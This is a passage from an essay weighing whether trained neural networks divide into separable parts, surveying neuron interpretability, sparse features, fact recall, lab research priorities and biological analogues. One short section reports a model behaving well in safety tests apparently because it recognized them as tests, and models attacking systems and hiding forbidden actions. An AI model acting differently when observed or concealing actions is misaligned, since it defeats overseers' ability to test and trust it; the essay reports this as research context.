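The figure also depends on what counts as one job. In Cammarata's example, a neuron that detects the sound "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sound. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts all three detections as related. Someone who saw only the first and last steps might call the neuron polysemantic.

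Weak activations make the count harder still. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many such responses one includes. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as interpretable as transcoder features when they looked at the strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable when they sampled the whole range. Bricken and colleagues' rater also looked at the whole range, and gave neurons a median score of 0. The disagreement between 2023 and 2026 is therefore partly about which activations to examine, and may also be partly about which models, since Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons.

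Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the model hardly uses them. Tigges, Kowal and three of their Goodfire colleagues, including Cammarata, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts, which means it divides the neurons in a layer into groups called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

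The 2.9 per cent rise in loss is not negligible. If loss falls as slowly with computing power as in the earlier illustration, we would expect the same rise from training with about 44 per cent less computing power. The weak activations contribute to the model's performance, so an explanation that leaves them out is incomplete.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's influential activations by which neurons drove them and which they affected. Most neurons had either one group or one that was far more important than the rest, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, but this is easy when the passages are about Colorado, for example. A harder test used the description to simulate the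 neuron's activation on each word. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

The choice of texts in these tests also matters. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would still hold for gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron with one role on ordinary text could have another on unusual text. By Burnston's standard, that would not make the network irreducibly integrated as long as the neuron's role was clear in each context, but an investigator would have to check many more contexts.

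### What neurons add, and what sets them off

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have the same effect on the output each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and for the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Someone who looked only at the inputs would call it polysemantic.

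Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This counts against the idea that a typical neuron carries several unrelated meanings whenever it fires. A neuron could still add a concept on some occasions and subtract it on others to do a different job. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons but remain readable.

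Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested practical uses of neurons. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse features had also performed worse than such classifiers, but neurons require no additional training.

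Another reason that neurons look more polysemantic than they are is that one word can have several meanings. A neuron that responds to both river banks and financial banks seems to combine two concepts, but it may only be recognizing the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured the overlap $O$ between the neurons that two sentences activate at a chosen word. The word, its meaning, both or neither could be the same in the two sentences. They then calculated

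$$R = \frac{O_{\text{same word only}} - O_{\text{same meaning only}}}{O_{\text{both}} - O_{\text{neither}}}$$

which is positive if sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. It was positive in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, the overlap was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning, which gives an $R$ of 0.45. In GPT-2, $R$ fell from 0.74 to 0.29 between the early and late layers, as we would expect if the model works out the meaning as it goes.

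About 57 per cent of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose ambiguous words for their data, so the share may be lower in ordinary text. When they adjusted the standard score to account for shared words in GPT-2, only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the neurons changed category. They call this a conservative lower bound, but on present evidence shared words explain only a minority of apparently polysemantic neurons.

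The problem persisted with sparse autoencoders. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active on ambiguous words did not separate the words' meanings. One GPT-2 feature, automatically labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", responded to 232 ambiguous words and was active on almost half of all inputs.

### Neurons in different models and at different sizes

A good description of a neuron doesn't prove that the neuron is one of the network's own parts. Heap and colleagues found that automatic labels can score well even on a random network, so neurons need the same controls as sparse features. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons do within circuits.

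Comparisons between models give more direct evidence that neurons are not arbitrary directions. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same inputs through pairs of independently trained models and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart. They call the matched neurons Rosetta neurons. Untrained networks produced very few matches, so the Rosetta neurons reflect something the models learned.

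But Rosetta neurons make up a shrinking share of larger models. Their number grows in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60 per cent. Rosetta neurons become more selective as models grow, while other neurons remain less selective. This is hard to reconcile with the view that nearly all neurons are clean, although a neuron can have a clear role in one model without a counterpart in another.

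inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity that Tigges and colleagues found in one model holds more widely. The study covered 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep active for each token if its loss is to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Within every family of ordinary models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose.

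| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share of neurons they kept was about 18 per cent by inneratom-ai's count, rather than about 8 per cent. The higher figure includes the neurons in one expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

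These results measure how long an explanation would have to be, but do not show that neurons depend on one another. A network could be irreducibly integrated with 100 active neurons or fully separable with 286,000. The study's title fits its evidence only if "clean" means few neurons are active.

### The disputed role of superposition

If most neurons have one main role, superposition cannot be the usual explanation for how they behave. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that language models use something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not in MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, sparse autoencoders could still be useful for the residual stream, which has no nonlinear function to single out particular axes.

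Other work from 2026 treats the question as open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that polysemantic neurons also arise in networks with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes in a trained model. Cammarata has given good reasons to doubt the standard explanation of InceptionV1, but the standard explanation of language models is contested and has not been refuted.

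### Effect on the inductive rule

The 2026 work makes the old judgment of neurons look more premature. The usual account of sparse features includes the claim that single neurons lack separate roles. If most neurons do have separate roles, that claim was a mistaken concession to the old judgment.

Sparse features are no longer the only evidence that some decomposition exists. In the earlier calculation, $g$ was the probability that sparse features had really overturned a verdict of integration. Suppose we extend $g$ to include neurons and raise it from 0.5 to 0.8. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that the next verdict will be reversed rises from about 58 to 63 per cent. For someone who initially expected one reversal in ten, it rises from about 14 to 17 per cent. The increases are small because sparse features and neurons both bear on the same single verdict, and it remains doubtful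 that anyone had given that verdict.

The new work also changes the case for a shared cause, which we would need to generalize from one reversal. Superposition was the obvious candidate, but Cammarata blames weak tools and flawed architectures instead. Weak tools might well have affected other judgments. The explanation from flawed architectures weakens the claim that judgments of irreducibility are usually premature, because a badly trained layer may really be hard to divide. The judgment of that layer would then have been right, and researchers would have got a readable network by building a different one.

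Claim (c), that failing to find parts in one basis is weak evidence of integration, is still true, but this case may no longer illustrate it. The standard lesson was that researchers had looked at the wrong units. On the new reading, they had looked at the right units with poor methods. Let $u$ again be the chance that investigators did not try the right division of a decomposable network, and let $v$ be the chance that they tried it and failed to recognize it. If we start at even odds and the search fails, the probability that the network has parts is

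$$\frac{u + v}{1 + u + v}$$

With $u$ at 0.2, raising $v$ from 0 to 0.4 increases this from about 17 to about 38 per cent, though it still can't exceed 50 per cent. Anyone assessing a new verdict should therefore ask which activations, texts and measures of influence the investigators used, as well as which units.

Early researchers took neurons to be a network's natural parts, later ones replaced them with sparse features, and some have now gone back to neurons. A sceptic could infer from this history that announced decompositions are usually premature too. This induction is as weak as the original, and for the same reasons, but anyone who relies on the reversal of the old verdict still has to explain why the latest correction should last when the previous one is already in dispute. The estimate that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job was weeks old when inneratom-ai announced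 a labelling study to test it.

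## Other integration verdicts about trained networks

The inductive rule is about trained networks in general, so testing it requires cases beyond polysemantic neurons, which nobody clearly judged to be irreducible. Researchers rarely give outright integration verdicts. More often they voice a suspicion, or report a finding that would support a verdict if it held up. The list includes these cases because it would be nearly empty without them.

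### Modular addition and the days of the week

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network that had learned modular addition, which here means adding two whole numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. Networks that learn this task first memorize the training examples, and much later they suddenly start getting unseen examples right as well.

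The parts turned out to be waves. For a frequency $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, the network converts the inputs $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$. It combines them using identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right. One frequency would be unreliable, because some wrong answer always scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998, against 1 for the right one. The network used five, and a wrong answer that comes close on one frequency usually does badly on another. When the researchers removed all the other frequencies, the network's predictions improved.

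This is a clear success for decomposition, but it probably didn't overturn an earlier verdict, since nobody seems to have declared such networks inseparable beforehand. The explanation has also needed qualifying, because Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes in a network's design or starting weights can lead it to a different procedure for the same task, and that some networks run several procedures in parallel.

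Most work on sparse features assumes that each feature has a single fixed direction $\phi$, so that, in the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, we can detect it by computing $\phi^{\top}h(x)$ from the activations $h(x)$. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two directions. They call such a feature "irreducible" if no change of coordinates splits it into two features that vary independently or that never occur together. A circle is irreducible in this sense because a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values, so the two are not independent, and both are usually nonzero, so they do occur together. By moving the activations around the circle, Engels and colleagues could change a model's answer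 to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

The circle is irreducible, but it is one part with one role, and researchers could find it and change it separately from the rest of the network. The finding overturned only the assumption that every part is one-dimensional.

### Self-repair and tangled weights

A common way to learn what part of a network does is to disable it and see what changes. Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that this can mislead. They disabled one attention layer (which moves information between words) in a language model with 7 billion parameters, and a later attention layer often partly compensated. If what one layer does depends on whether another is working, their roles are not fully separate.

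McGrath and colleagues nevertheless described the layers as relatively loosely coupled, because disabling one usually affected only a few of those after it. That is close to what near-decomposability requires. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models and traced some of it to specific causes. One cause involves hardly any coordination. A language model rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before its output, so removing one contribution enlarges the rest. Suppose the stream has 3 units in the direction of the right answer and 4 in a perpendicular direction. Its length is 5, so the answer's value after rescaling is 3/5, or 0.6. Removing a part that contributed 1 unit to the answer would lower this to 2/5, or 0.4, if the length stayed at 5. But the length falls to $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$, so the value is about 0.45, and rescaling has offset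 nearly a quarter of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it can restore up to 30 per cent of an attention head's direct effect.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, comes much closer to an integration verdict. They compared pairs of tiny networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull, by turning each pixel's position into a colour. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained in the ordinary way to copy the finished picture. Changing a single weight in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or close one of its eyes, while changing a weight in the trained network tended to distort the picture in several unrelated ways. Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation",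 and suspect that large models do too.

The bred network is a useful control because it shows that the test can find parts. But the test treats single weights and neurons as the units, which may have given the bred network an advantage. Breeding alters a few connections at a time, and people keep the changes that look sensible, so it favours networks whose individual connections do sensible things. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights together, so it is less likely to line parts up with single weights. The trained network might still have parts along other directions, since a failed search in one basis is weak evidence of integration (claim (c)).

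### Interactions that linear features miss

A sparse autoencoder adds its features together, and each contributes in the same way regardless of the others. Claflin (2026) argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that this leaves out how features combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy alongside "birthday" but anxiety alongside "diagnosis". A neuron that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about the pair, such as "fashionable", rather than storing two unrelated features to save space.

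To test this, Claflin trained a dictionary of 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, and then a second model that predicted the dictionary's errors from its features. The second model had a linear part, which added a fixed vector for each active feature, and a nonlinear part, which used products of pairs of features. Together they reduced the error by 23.4 per cent. The nonlinear part accounted for only 4.5 per cent of that reduction, or about 1 per cent of the original error.

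Nor does the linear part show that features interact. If feature $i$ has strength $z_i$ and direction $d_i$, and the linear part adds $w_i$ for it, then

$$\sum_i z_i d_i + \sum_i z_i w_i = \sum_i z_i (d_i + w_i)$$

which is an ordinary dictionary with adjusted directions.

The nonlinear part looked more important when Claflin trained everything together. Alone, with only 3 per cent of the parameters, it reduced the distortion in the model's predictions by 8.6 per cent. But the linear part alone reduced it by 50.9 per cent, and the two together by 51.9 per cent, so the nonlinear part's products added one percentage point to what the linear part's sum achieved. Claflin also found a feature of the nonlinear part whose effect on the model's word choice depended jointly on formality and emotion. This is better evidence of a real interaction, though it concerns one feature in one layer, and the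 result was only moderately significant ($p = 0.027$).

Even a real interaction can come from an incomplete list of parts. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) demonstrates this with transformers compiled from known programs, in which one component detects the sequence AB. A sum was enough to describe what the detector did when the list of coordinates included the finished detector, but the description needed a product when the list had only the current and previous tokens. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, independently and equally often. The best formula of the form $\alpha a + \beta b + \gamma$ explains only two thirds of the variance in $ab$. If $ab$ is added to the list as its own part, a sum explains all of it.

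Claflin accepts that a much larger sparse autoencoder might learn some of the missing combinations as features. But a dictionary of 50,000 features has about 1.25 billion pairs, and adding an entry for every pair could make any pairwise interaction disappear. At some point, such a dictionary becomes a record of individual cases rather than a division into parts with separate roles.

### Fact recall

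A record of cases may be the best available explanation for some of the facts a network has learned. In 2023 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain how the language model Pythia 2.8B produces the correct sport for each of 1,500 athletes. The team disabled parts of the model and narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. It could read the sport from the output of those layers, but could not explain how the neurons got from the name to the sport. The researchers gave up after the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work. By then they suspected that the mechanism was fundamentally uninterpretable, though they said they were far from being able to rule out an explanation.

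They then argued that there may have been little to find. In a pure memorization task, known examples help us predict new ones only by showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help us guess Donovan Mitchell's team. A network that solves a task by a general rule should have intermediate steps that correspond to steps of the rule, as the waves do in the modular addition network. Without a rule, an intermediate state can represent either something general but irrelevant, such as the first name being George, or an arbitrary mixture of individual cases, such as 3 for LeBron James plus 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. Neither explains how the network gets the sport right, so the only complete explanation left is the table of names and sports.

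Suppose, for example, that two neurons classify four athletes, and that a positive total means basketball and a negative total means baseball.

| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | −1 | +2 | Basketball |
| Q | +1 | −3 | −2 | Baseball |
| R | −1 | +2 | +1 | Basketball |
| S | −2 | +1 | −1 | Baseball |

Each neuron alone gives the correct answer for two of the four athletes, no better than guessing, but together they give the correct answer for all four. The eight numbers fully explain the result, and no shorter description of either neuron would.

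The example also shows that a network can be unreadable without being integrated. The two neurons work independently and their outputs add up, but no one could state their roles without listing athletes. The neurons in Pythia depend on each other more, because the five layers build on one another, but the argument about memorization does not rely on that dependence.

The argument has two further limits. First, a network could store facts readably by using one neuron per athlete, so the argument shows only that training has no particular reason to produce readable steps. Second, few real tasks are pure memorization. To form English plurals, one can add "s" and memorize exceptions such as "children". Even with athletes, predicting the sport from the last part of the name worked better than guessing. Google DeepMind expects a network to have readable features for rules of thumb where they help,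 and to need a table only for the exceptions.

The team also trained toy networks to memorize random labels for pairs of integers, and found them no easier to interpret. Nanda led both this project and the one on modular addition, which also starts from pairs of integers. The networks differed in design, but the most obvious difference is that addition follows a rule and random labels do not. If that explains the different outcomes, how far a network divides into readable parts depends on what it has learned, and the rate of premature verdicts on rule-like tasks would tell us little about the rate on memorized ones.

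Other stages of recall have been easier to divide. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose effects add up. Some parts of the model respond to the Colosseum and promote words connected with it, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others respond to the request for a country and promote the names of countries. If each group adds 2 points to every word it promotes, "Italy" gets 4, while "Rome" and "France" get 2 each.

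Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, suggests that recall is a basic operation in deep networks. If a layer multiplies its input activations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ by a matrix with columns $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the result is $\sum_j z_j w_j$. We can think of each column $w_j$ as stored information, which the layer retrieves in proportion to $z_j$. Beckmann contrasts this with the more familiar idea that networks combine simple features into complex ones, as when a vision network detects a car from windows and wheels. On this account, an investigator who looks for a chain of combinations may find none, because the network is retrieving stored information.

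In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap studied how a model recalls facts by looking at what its neurons add to its output. They usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so the facts were indeed spread out. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and recall ran along several paths that the researchers could interpret.

This overturns the inference that a fact spread over many neurons must be unreadable, but not the argument about memorization, which concerned how a network gets from a name to a fact. A neuron that adds "basketball" after certain names has a readable output, but the only explanation for why it responds to those names and not others may be a list. Google DeepMind had deliberately set aside features such as "plays basketball", reasoning that they become available only after the lookup. The two groups also studied different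 models.

Shone and Dunlap's result is therefore better described as a change of category than a reversal. It explains recall by what the parts contribute but leaves open how the network selects them. Someone could reverse the verdict by tracing the 1,500 athletes through the same five layers of Pythia and finding readable steps between name and sport.

### The cases together

Two earlier cases also belong on the list. In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Garon judged that a network stores its answers together, with no separate record of each. A 2026 finding, based on the LBMask method, is that networks with distributed representations do not divide into modules.

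| Verdict or suspicion | Grounds | Later search or closer look | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network has no separate record of each fact (1990) | All 16 answers share the same weights | Sparse features divide activations, not weights | Standing |
| Networks that learn modular addition are opaque | Sudden success that nobody could explain, but no recorded verdict | Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies | Overturned, if it counts |
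| Some features are irreducible | Days of the week form a circle | The circle is one part with one role | Narrowed to the inside of a part |
| Layers change roles when others fail | Self-repair after a layer is disabled | Few later layers respond, and rescaling explains some of the repair | Narrowed |
| Training tangles a network's parts | Changing one weight distorts a picture in several ways | None that settles it | Standing for small networks |
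| Features interact in ways a sum misses | Products of features reduce a dictionary's errors | Claflin's own figures give products a small share | Narrowed |
| Fact lookup has no readable steps | A failed search and an argument about memorization | Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs | Standing for the lookup |
| Distributed networks have no modules (2026) | LBMask failed on a news-sorting task | None that settles it | Standing |

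At most one of the eight cases, modular addition, is a reversal. If we count it as one, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next verdict will be overturned at 2/10, or 20 per cent. If we drop it because nobody gave the verdict, the chance is 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If we keep it and also count every narrowed case as a reversal, the chance is 50 per cent. None of these figures supports claim (b), that most integration verdicts about trained networks are premature. They do not refute it either, because standing verdicts may still be overturned, and three of the four date from 2023 or later.

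In each of the narrowed cases, the interaction was real but confined to one plane, a few later layers or a small remainder. We would expect this if networks are nearly decomposable, since near-decomposability allows parts to interact weakly. Finding an interaction therefore does not by itself give a reason for an integration verdict, which depends on how large and widespread the interaction is.

### How the cases reached the list

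These eight cases are not a random sample. Modular addition suits a researcher who hopes to find parts, because the network is small and the task has an exact mathematical structure. Google DeepMind chose the task of recalling athletes' sports partly because it seemed close to pure memorization, which made success less likely. Networks would look more decomposable if the list had more arithmetic and less trivia.

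Some failures also go unpublished. When a reader asked about the toy networks that had memorized random labels, the Google DeepMind researchers explained that they had left those experiments out of their posts because the results were all negative. We know about this omission only because the posts mentioned the experiments in passing. Researchers who find nothing usually have little reason to mention it, so published work probably overstates how often a search for parts succeeds. Some of the unpublished failures might also have led to integration verdicts.

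Studies that report how many attempts they made are therefore especially valuable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on a single prompt. The case studies, which include how the model plans a rhyme before writing the line and how it adds two numbers, are all successes, but the researchers also say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

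We can't treat the three quarters of cases without a satisfying explanation as integrated, because a graph can also fail when the dictionary lacks the right features or when the method doesn't explain why attention layers move the information they do. The true share of decomposable cases could be anywhere from 25 per cent, if none of the failures has a decomposition, to 100 per cent, if all of them do. Even the lower figure assumes that the satisfying explanations were correct. The researchers also chose the prompts and judged the results, so the share might be different for prompts drawn from ordinary use.

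### The opposite induction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott draw the opposite lesson from the history of the field in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that announced breakthroughs have repeatedly caused excitement and that none has stood the test of time, so we should assume that mechanistic interpretability will not work out. They give five examples:

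- Feature visualization, which generates the image a neuron responds to most, often produced strange pictures, and many neurons responded to unrelated things.
- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a decision, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random ones.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one collection of sentences and a different one on another.
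- Researchers spent months finding components of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that perform one task, and the components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Five failures in five trials would give a 6/7 (about 86 per cent) chance of another failure by Laplace's rule, but this figure is no better founded than the 2/3 from a single reversal, because Hendrycks and Hiscott chose their examples to illustrate disappointment. They leave out modular addition, whose decomposition has held up, with qualifications, since 2023.

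The examples are also of different kinds. Saliency maps pick out parts of the input and do not divide the network. The BERT neuron is the closest to an overturned decomposition, because the role assigned to a part did not hold up. In Chinchilla, the explanation was incomplete rather than wrong. With feature visualization, the network and the technique may both have contributed to the problem. Cammarata attributes the disorder in InceptionV1's late layers to its architecture and says weak tools made those layers look more disordered than they were.

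A good induction from few cases needs a common cause, and Hendrycks and Hiscott do offer one. They argue that large models, like the weather, are complex systems with countless weak, nonlinear connections. On their view, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to compress terabytes of weights into about a paragraph, and would lose the exceptions that matter for safety. This is a serious argument against hoping for short explanations, but it doesn't support integration, because something can be long and still separable. Nobody can summarize a telephone directory in a paragraph, for example, even though its entries are separate.

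Another of their arguments supports the opposite conclusion. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers, and infer that individual components reveal little. But if the other layers work much as before, they cannot depend very heavily on the missing one. McGrath and colleagues interpreted similar results this way.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more honest. A pattern that can be changed with predictable and limited effects is a good candidate for a part with its own role. The method's success would therefore be evidence against an integration verdict, even if it showed that researchers had wasted their time on neurons and circuits. Their conclusion that the field deserves less money could be right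 even if a network is fully decomposable, since finding the parts may cost too much or bring too little benefit.

### Two laboratories change direction

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up that goal in favour of solving problems on the way to making advanced AI safe. They explain that rapid progress in AI had created new problems and opportunities, and that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach to them, but they say they cannot rule out that it would work with more time and investment.

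The main example is from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognized that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They could do this after finding one useful direction, without explaining the rest of the model.

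The team also regrets how it studied sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how accurate a reconstruction needed to be. It learned more from practical tests, such as using sparse features as detectors. The results of those tests were mostly disappointing, but they are evidence only about this method, not about whether networks have parts.

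Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, and that it now prioritizes work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss something. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

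Only the last of these reasons is about how far networks can be decomposed, and "difficult" is much weaker than "impossible". The others would justify the change even if every network had separable parts that would take ten years to find. Suppose a laboratory would change direction with probability 0.8 if networks were irreducibly integrated, and 0.6 if they were decomposable but slow to analyse. If we start from even odds, news of one such change raises the probability of integration to only about 57 per cent. The second change adds less evidence than the first because the two teams read the same results and faced similar pressures. Researchers at both laboratories were also still finding parts. Shone and Dunlap published their work on readable neurons, done at Anthropic, ten days before Lindsey's announcement.

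## Integration verdicts in biology and neuroscience

Eight cases from trained networks are too few to estimate how often integration verdicts are premature, and most of them are recent. Biologists have argued for much longer about whether living things divide into parts with separate roles, and experiments have settled some of their disputes. If integration verdicts in biology have usually been premature, that might be a reason to expect the same of verdicts about trained networks.

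### Fermentation

In 1860 the chemist Louis Pasteur argued that alcoholic fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide, is inseparable from the life of the yeast cells. Justus von Liebig and others thought it was ordinary chemistry. Chemists who ground up yeast failed to get it to ferment sugar, which favoured Pasteur's view.

In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand, squeezed out the juice in a hydraulic press and added sugar to preserve it. The juice contained no living cells, but it began to give off carbon dioxide. Buchner's predecessors were right to look for a chemical process in the remains of the cells, but their methods had probably destroyed it.

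Buchner's own explanation was too simple, because he attributed fermentation to a single substance, which he named zymase. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young forced yeast juice through a gelatin filter and found that the residue and the filtered liquid could ferment sugar only when combined. By about 1940 biochemists had replaced zymase with a chain of twelve reactions, each with its own enzyme. Some early reactions use up ATP, an energy-carrying molecule that later ones produce, and the last reaction restores a helper molecule that a middle one needs. The enzymes therefore depend on one another, but a chemist can purify each one and say what it does, so in Bechtel and Richardson's terms this is an integrated system.

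Pasteur had tied fermentation to living cells without claiming that the parts of a cell lack separate roles, so this case is only loosely an integration verdict. Buchner refuted the inference, drawn from failed attempts with broken cells, that only whole cells can ferment sugar.

### Nerve cells

In 1873 Camillo Golgi described a silver stain that blackens a few nerve cells completely and leaves their neighbours clear. Golgi concluded from these stains that the fibres of different cells join in a continuous net and that nerve cells act together instead of individually. Santiago Ramón y Cajal improved the stain and used it on the brains of birds and very young animals, whose fibres mostly lack the fatty sheath that keeps the stain out. In 1888 he reported that the fibres end close to other cells without joining them.

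Golgi and Cajal shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, and Golgi used his lecture to attack Cajal's theory. Light microscopes could not settle the dispute, because the gap between two nerve cells is typically about 20 nanometres wide, roughly a tenth of the smallest detail a light microscope can resolve. Electron microscopes showed the gap in the 1950s.

But Cajal's rule has exceptions. In 1959 Edwin Furshpan and David Potter found that electric current passes directly between certain nerve cells in crayfish, and later researchers found similar connections in the brains of mammals. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues reported that some nerve cells in a young comb jelly, a small sea animal, fuse into a continuous net like the one Golgi had mistakenly described in the brains he studied.

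Cajal showed only where one cell ends and the next begins, and separate cells need not have separate roles. Programmers define the neurons of an artificial network as separate units, yet this has not settled whether each has its own role.

### Memory

In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), Karl Lashley described training rats to run mazes and removing different amounts of cortex from different places. The rats' performance depended on how much he had removed and hardly at all on where. He concluded that, for this kind of learning, any part of the cortex can fill the role of any other, a property he called equipotentiality.

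Separate parts could have produced the same result. Suppose a rat finds its way by sight, touch, smell and its sense of its own movement, and each depends on a different area of cortex. Suppose also that removing any one area adds ten errors and removing any two adds twenty. The experimenter would find that the number of errors depends only on the amount of damage, even though each area does a different job. The psychologist Walter Hunter made an objection of this kind in 1930.

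Later researchers found much more specific effects. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed most of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Scoville and Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, though his intelligence was unimpaired.

Memory and learning depend on other parts of the brain too, so the conclusion that the brain stores memories in the hippocampus was too simple as well. Molaison still remembered much of his earlier life. Milner found that he got better from day to day at tracing a star seen in a mirror, though he did not remember having done it before. In 1984 David McCormick and Richard Thompson showed that damage to a small region of a rabbit's cerebellum abolishes a blink the animal has learned to make at a sound, but not its reflex blink at a puff of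 air.

Lashley was right that no single spot in the cortex contains the memory of an event, because each memory involves cells in many regions. But the evidence since 1957 indicates that those regions are not interchangeable.

### Mixed selectivity

A more recent verdict, which still has defenders, is about single cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember which two objects they had seen and in what order. Many cells responded to combinations of conditions. For example, a cell might respond to a particular object only if it came second, and only in one version of the task.

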